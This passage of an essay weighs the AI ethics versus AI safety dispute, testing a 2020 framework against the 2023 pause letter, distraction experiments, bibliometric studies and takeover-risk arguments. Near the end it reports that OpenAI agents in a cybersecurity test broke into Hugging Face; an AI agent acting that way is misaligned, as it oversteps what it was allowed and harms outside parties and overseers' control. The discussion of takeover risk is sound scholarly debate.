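The definition does not explain the omissions very well. Developers at the frontier train ever larger models on ever more computing power, so environmental impact fits the definition. Labour market effects stayed in, although they are among the broadest social impacts. "Frontier" is about capabilities, but the main reason for choosing it is about certainty, which is a separate dimension among the four in the 2020 paper. A risk can come from the most advanced systems and still be fairly well understood. Prunkl and Whittlestone had criticised the old labels for conflating such dimensions.

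The narrower scope also affects the section on autonomy. Prunkl's 2022 list of threats to agency began with biased software that keeps people from health care, followed by surveillance and military drones. Bengio and colleagues mention that AI can influence institutions' decisions about people, but they discuss none of these examples and concentrate on skills, mental health, AI companions and the quality of information. The omitted topics are mostly the ones AI ethics researchers would have looked for first.

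A division of labour also needs someone to study the problems that none of its parts cover. For example, the 2026 edition would not cover lending software that shut poor districts out of credit for generations, because the software is not general-purpose AI and because the harm is a form of bias. If the bodies that study bias treat it only as a present harm, nobody will examine whether the harm lasts.

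## Does the argument survive the later dispute between the two communities?

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it. The letter cited "Stochastic Parrots", a well-known paper on the dangers of language models, whose four listed authors quickly distanced themselves from the letter. According to Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*, they agreed with some of its recommendations, such as watermarks for synthetic media, but objected to the "fearmongering and AI hype". In DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, they traced the harms of AI to "the acts of people and corporations deploying automated systems".

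One of the four, Margaret Mitchell, was by then chief ethical scientist at the AI company Hugging Face. In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, she complained that the letter set priorities that suited the institute's supporters. The Musk Foundation was a major donor to the institute. "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have," she said. In May the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement ranking extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and more objections followed.

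In *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023), Thorburn and colleagues collected the grievances of both sides but warned that the two sides were partly stereotypes. People in AI ethics felt that safety researchers dismissed their expertise and took funding, students and influence over government away from them. Some had lost their jobs for raising concerns at companies that now invested heavily in AI safety. People in AI safety complained that ethicists dismissed worries about uncontrollable AI without sound arguments and called them a fetish or a religion. They also resented the charge that their concerns came from racism or eugenics.

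The later dispute is partly about manners, and very little of it is about what "near-term" means. Thorburn and colleagues had heard of safety researchers who went to ethics conferences and asked people directly why they dismissed the risk of rogue AI. That may be ordinary conversation among safety researchers, but the ethicists felt interrogated.

Thorburn and colleagues say the main difference is arguably how likely each side thinks uncontrollable AI is. Suppose two researchers agree that an AI takeover would kill all eight billion people alive, and that every life counts the same. If one puts the probability of a takeover at one in ten and the other at one in a million, the first expects 800 million deaths and the second 8,000. They could agree on all values and definitions and still want to spend money very differently.

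Prunkl and Whittlestone found that empirical beliefs underlie people's priorities, and these could include beliefs about how likely disaster is. But none of their four dimensions measures how likely a researcher thinks disaster is. The closest is certainty, which concerns whether a researcher prefers well-understood problems, but someone can dislike speculative research and still think disaster quite likely.

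### Attention, money and power

The case against bridging the two communities is that talk of extinction does damage, so ethicists should oppose it rather than accommodate it. In *No need to wait for the future*, a May 2023 comment for the University of Oxford, Mittelstadt and Wachter wrote that dwelling on imagined catastrophes "diverts attention from real ethical dangers posed now by AI". They meant recruitment software that favours men because it has learned that most computer experts are men, cheaply produced misinformation, and data centres that use enormous amounts of water.

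The four dimensions help a little here. When Mittelstadt and Wachter write of "long-term imagined risks", they conflate when a harm will occur with how certain it is, which is the habit Prunkl and Whittlestone criticised. Mittelstadt and Wachter also list carbon emissions, whose effects will last a long time, among present dangers. But they could accept this correction and still object that attention should go to well-documented harms, however long the effects last. The dimensions would then describe their position accurately but give them no reason to change it.

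The complaint about companies is harder to answer. According to Thorburn and colleagues, talk of extinction can help AI companies shape regulation in their favour, recruit staff, and attract investment by making the technology sound immensely powerful. *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks* (Sætra and Danaher, 2023) reports that the computer scientist Joanna Bryson called the extinction statement "openly regulatory interference" and suggested that its real purpose was to slow or misdirect the European Union's AI Act. Companies can exploit such warnings just as easily if the risk is real, and sincere academics can help them do so without meaning to.

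Prunkl and Whittlestone asked researchers to state their assumptions and try to understand each other's motives. That is good advice for people who argue in good faith and lose nothing by being candid. But a company that wanted to delay regulation would be unlikely to admit it just because someone asked for clearer terms, and a critic who suspected it would have no reason to believe its answer. The 2020 paper also doesn't offer a way to settle questions about power, such as who gets grants and who advises ministers.

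Critics are still pressing the objection. The science writer Philip Ball made it twice in autumn 2026, in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* and in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, where he describes extinction as a story that the AI industry itself has imposed. Mittelstadt and Wachter (2026), in *AI's existential crisis*, argue that the people whose money supports AI should insist on more than talk of growth when its own makers say it could threaten humanity's existence. Someone who takes those risks seriously could make the same demand.

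Other critics object more narrowly. *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025) sets out the position of the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, which takes long-term risks seriously but thinks superintelligence gets too much attention, given that highly capable models already need urgent governance. The four dimensions describe this view well because they allow a concern for distant effects to be combined with a focus on existing systems, whereas the old labels would have made AlgorithmWatch choose between the two.

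### Evidence on distraction

Whether talk of extinction distracts people from AI's immediate harms is partly an empirical question. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three preregistered online experiments, run in 2024 with 10,800 participants, 1,500 in Britain and the rest in the United States. Some participants read five news headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Depending on the experiment, participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were and how much they would matter.

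The existential headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms, which participants rated as more likely than catastrophe. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, the only result that suggested distraction. This difference narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for the number of tests (p = 0.051). The effect did not appear in the third and largest experiment.

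This is good evidence against the simplest form of the objection, that people who hear about extinction stop caring about bias. But the participants read a few headlines once, and the rating scales let them worry about every risk at the same time, while a ministry with a single AI team can't work on every risk at once. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, a September 2026 review, likewise notes that the finding leaves open what happens to funding, expertise, institutional agendas and the attention of regulators.

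The evidence on institutions is thinner. Häggström cites Erich Grunewald's study of several measures of attention and resources after the two public statements of 2023. AI ethics seems to have gained substantially that year, but so much else was happening in AI that nobody can say why. Swoboda and colleagues, including Prunkl, rely on the same study. They also point to California, where in 2024 the governor signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models. They concede there may be some trade-offs, since removing bias from training data, for example, might do nothing about an existential threat. A critic who thinks the dispute is about power will notice that one co-author, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, though that doesn't make the argument wrong.

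Häggström also explains why more attention to safety need not mean less for ethics. As an invented example, suppose each field gets 50 of 100 grants, and alarm about extinction raises the total to 140. If the ethics share falls to 40 per cent, ethics researchers still get 56 grants, six more than before. But safety researchers now get 84, and ethics researchers could fairly complain about falling so far behind.

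Some evidence on the other side comes from Whittlestone, who by 2023 was head of AI policy at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank concerned with extreme risks. She told TIME that extreme risks were getting so much more attention that she was "almost worrying that that's gone too far". She said that inequality, disinformation and the concentration of power were getting less attention in British policy circles. This is one person's impression of one government, shortly before it hosted a summit on AI safety. But she had mostly worked on extreme risks herself and had no obvious reason to exaggerate.

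### When the stakes are extinction

The opposite argument is that the risk of human extinction should come first because extinction would be far worse than any present harm. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, has said that the prospect of machines replacing us as the most intelligent beings is a more serious threat than bias and discrimination. He added that bias and discrimination were happening now and "need to be confronted urgently". Häggström, who quotes him, accuses Gebru and her co-author Émile Torres of cutting this second part when they quoted the remark.

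Calling this a preference for extremity over certainty describes the argument but doesn't test it. Prunkl and Whittlestone had said that extremity and certainty were in tension, but not how much of one to give up for the other. *Big Bang, Low Bar*, a 2023 reply to a *Nature* editorial against "doomsday" talk, asks why we shouldn't care about both kinds of risk and the connections between them. Most people probably should, but a funder would still have to decide how to divide a budget between them.

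The dimensions are more useful for separating this argument from longtermism. Häggström still accepts the longtermist case for AI safety, but he no longer likes to use it in public. If AI might kill everyone within years, he says, there is no need to appeal to people who may live thousands of years from now. A safety researcher can therefore care about extremity without caring especially about the far future, and an attack on longtermism does not refute that researcher's argument.

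### Other ways to build a bridge

Whittlestone later told TIME that there were sometimes trade-offs between present and future risks but also many common solutions, such as "oversight and accountability and more scrutiny of tech companies". These solutions have an advantage over clearer vocabulary because people who distrust AI companies already want them. An independent inspector with the right to see a company's records could look for both racial bias and dangerous capabilities, though an inspector with only a week would still have to decide which to look for first.

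Sætra and Danaher suggest borrowing from corporate risk management and placing each risk on a grid by likelihood and impact. Extinction through runaway AI might be unlikely but have enormous effects, while discrimination by current systems is almost certain but smaller in scale. An organisation can then tolerate a risk, treat it, transfer it to someone else or stop the activity that causes it. They compare the situation to a chemicals company in which one executive worries about spills and another about whether the business will survive, and where a sensible board would deal with both.

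The grid adds a step that the four dimensions lack, in which somebody makes a decision. But it requires an estimate of likelihood, which is what the two sides disagree about most. The analogy also assumes a board, but nobody is in charge of AI research as a whole. Sætra and Danaher admit that the method won't satisfy everyone. They distinguish evaluating a risk from the politics of discussing it, and doubt that critics such as Bender, Gebru and Torres would fill in a grid with people whose agenda they distrust. They suggest that, at best, the two sides might cooperate on a few overlapping aims, such as auditing algorithms or banning military AI.

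Häggström finds the distinction between ethics and safety convenient and would keep it because it reflects a real division of labour. He would drop only the terms "near-term" and "long-term". He wants the two fields to ally against "accelerationists", who think the greatest danger is that regulation will slow AI down. An alliance demands less than mutual understanding, because the two groups can join for different reasons. Torres objects that safety researchers will join the accelerationists as soon as they think they can control superintelligence. Häggström concedes that the heads of the leading AI companies signed the extinction statement and raced ahead anyway. He also speculates that identity politics may explain why some ethicists dismiss existential risk, which seems unlikely to win them over as allies.

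### Harms that add up

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh makes the boldest connection in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), arguing that present harms could themselves become an existential catastrophe. On the conventional, "decisive" path, a superintelligent system causes the catastrophe in a single overwhelming event. On the "accumulative" path, smaller harms, usually called ethical or social risks, build up until they pass a critical threshold.

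*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* had made a related argument in 2022, that harms from existing AI could make other existential risks worse. For example, if AI-generated lies led two governments to misread each other in a nuclear crisis, the war would be the catastrophe and AI would have made it more likely. This is easily confused with an accumulative catastrophe, which need not involve a war. Disinformation, unemployment and concentrated power might weaken institutions for decades, each making the others harder to fix, until the institutions could no longer recover.

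Either idea would supply the mechanism that the 2020 paper lacked, but someone would need to show that it holds in each case. Many harms are local or reversible, and nobody knows where the threshold is. The International AI Safety Report 2026 called the related idea that harms to autonomy might accumulate "highly speculative", and that description applies here too.

An ethicist might also dislike the bargain. If discrimination deserves attention because it could contribute to the collapse of civilisation, then discrimination that harms only a small minority becomes a lower priority. Someone who works on discrimination because it is unjust may not want to justify her work that way.

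### Two fields that seldom write together

If bridging had worked, researchers in the two fields should be collaborating by now. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, studied 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They sorted the papers by keywords and mapped who wrote with whom, leaving out authors with only one paper. They found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one group. They also found that 16.9% of safety and ethics researchers could reach each other through at most five steps of co-authorship, compared with 21.5% when the safety and ethics labels were shuffled at random.

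The divide is real, then, but some of the numbers are less dramatic than they look. Roytburg and Miller stress that the best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58% of the shortest paths between the fields. With shuffled labels the figure was still 52.9%, so most of that concentration comes from the shape of the network rather than the split between ethics and safety. Of the authors they mapped, 51% count as "mixed" because their work matched keywords from both the ethics and safety lists.

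In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) had a language model score 3,555 papers, about half from AI ethics and half from AI safety, on how far each engaged with the other field and combined the concerns of both. The model classed 95.4% as "disengagement". Of the remaining 163 papers, 72 placed the two sets of concerns side by side, 59 built a real connection between them and 32 attacked the other field. Ethics papers were more than four times as likely as safety papers to attack, which fits Häggström's impression that most calls for the other side to be quiet come from ethicists. It also fits the ethicists' own account, since a group that thinks it is losing the competition for funding has more reason to complain.

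"Disengagement" is a strong word for most of these papers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define it as a deliberate refusal to engage, but their scoring also counts a paper on a technical fault that had no reason to mention ethics. Fewer than one paper in a hundred was openly hostile. In journals and conference proceedings, at least, the two fields mostly ignore each other. Prunkl and Whittlestone worried that the two camps misunderstood each other, but clearer terms can't do much for researchers who don't read the other camp's work.

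Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh recommend starting from shared problems. In one of their examples, methods for making language models less toxic have also biased them against marginalised groups. A safeguard can cause the kind of harm that ethicists study, and neither field can fix that alone.

Neither study can show why the fields are separate. Co-authorship does not show who reads whom, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh leave out funding, lobbying and other commercial interests, which they say "may be the primary drivers of radical confrontation". A study that followed grants and advisory posts over several years would give much more direct evidence about the distraction objection.

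### After the long term arrived

In 2020 an ambitious forecast that Häggström cites put the median date for transformative AI about thirty years away. By 2024 he was reporting estimates of under ten years, and he thought it confusing to call something "long-term" if many experts expected it within the decade. Mittelstadt and Wachter's 2023 assurance that AI was not on a path to surpass human intelligence also looks much less credible now.

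This supports Prunkl and Whittlestone on one important point. They had argued that a system's capabilities and the date of its effects were separate matters, and advanced capabilities have since arrived early enough to make the difference clear. If the camps had mainly disagreed about timing, they should have moved closer together as the dates moved closer together. Ball's articles suggest that at least some critics have not moved. They dispute how likely catastrophe is and who profits from warning about it.

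The map has aged less well as AI has progressed, because a research group whose topic counted as "advanced" in 2020 may now be studying products on sale without having changed topic. The tension between certainty and extremity has also eased a little, because researchers can now observe small failures of control instead of only imagining large ones. In July 2026, according to the independent evaluator METR, OpenAI agents undergoing a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, the company where Mitchell worked when she criticised the pause letter.

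A safety researcher would probably see that break-in as an early loss of control. An ethicist could answer, in the words of the 2023 statement, that it followed from "the acts of people and corporations", because a company had built the agents and run the test. Both descriptions are true, and Whittlestone's call for outside scrutiny of the company follows from either one.
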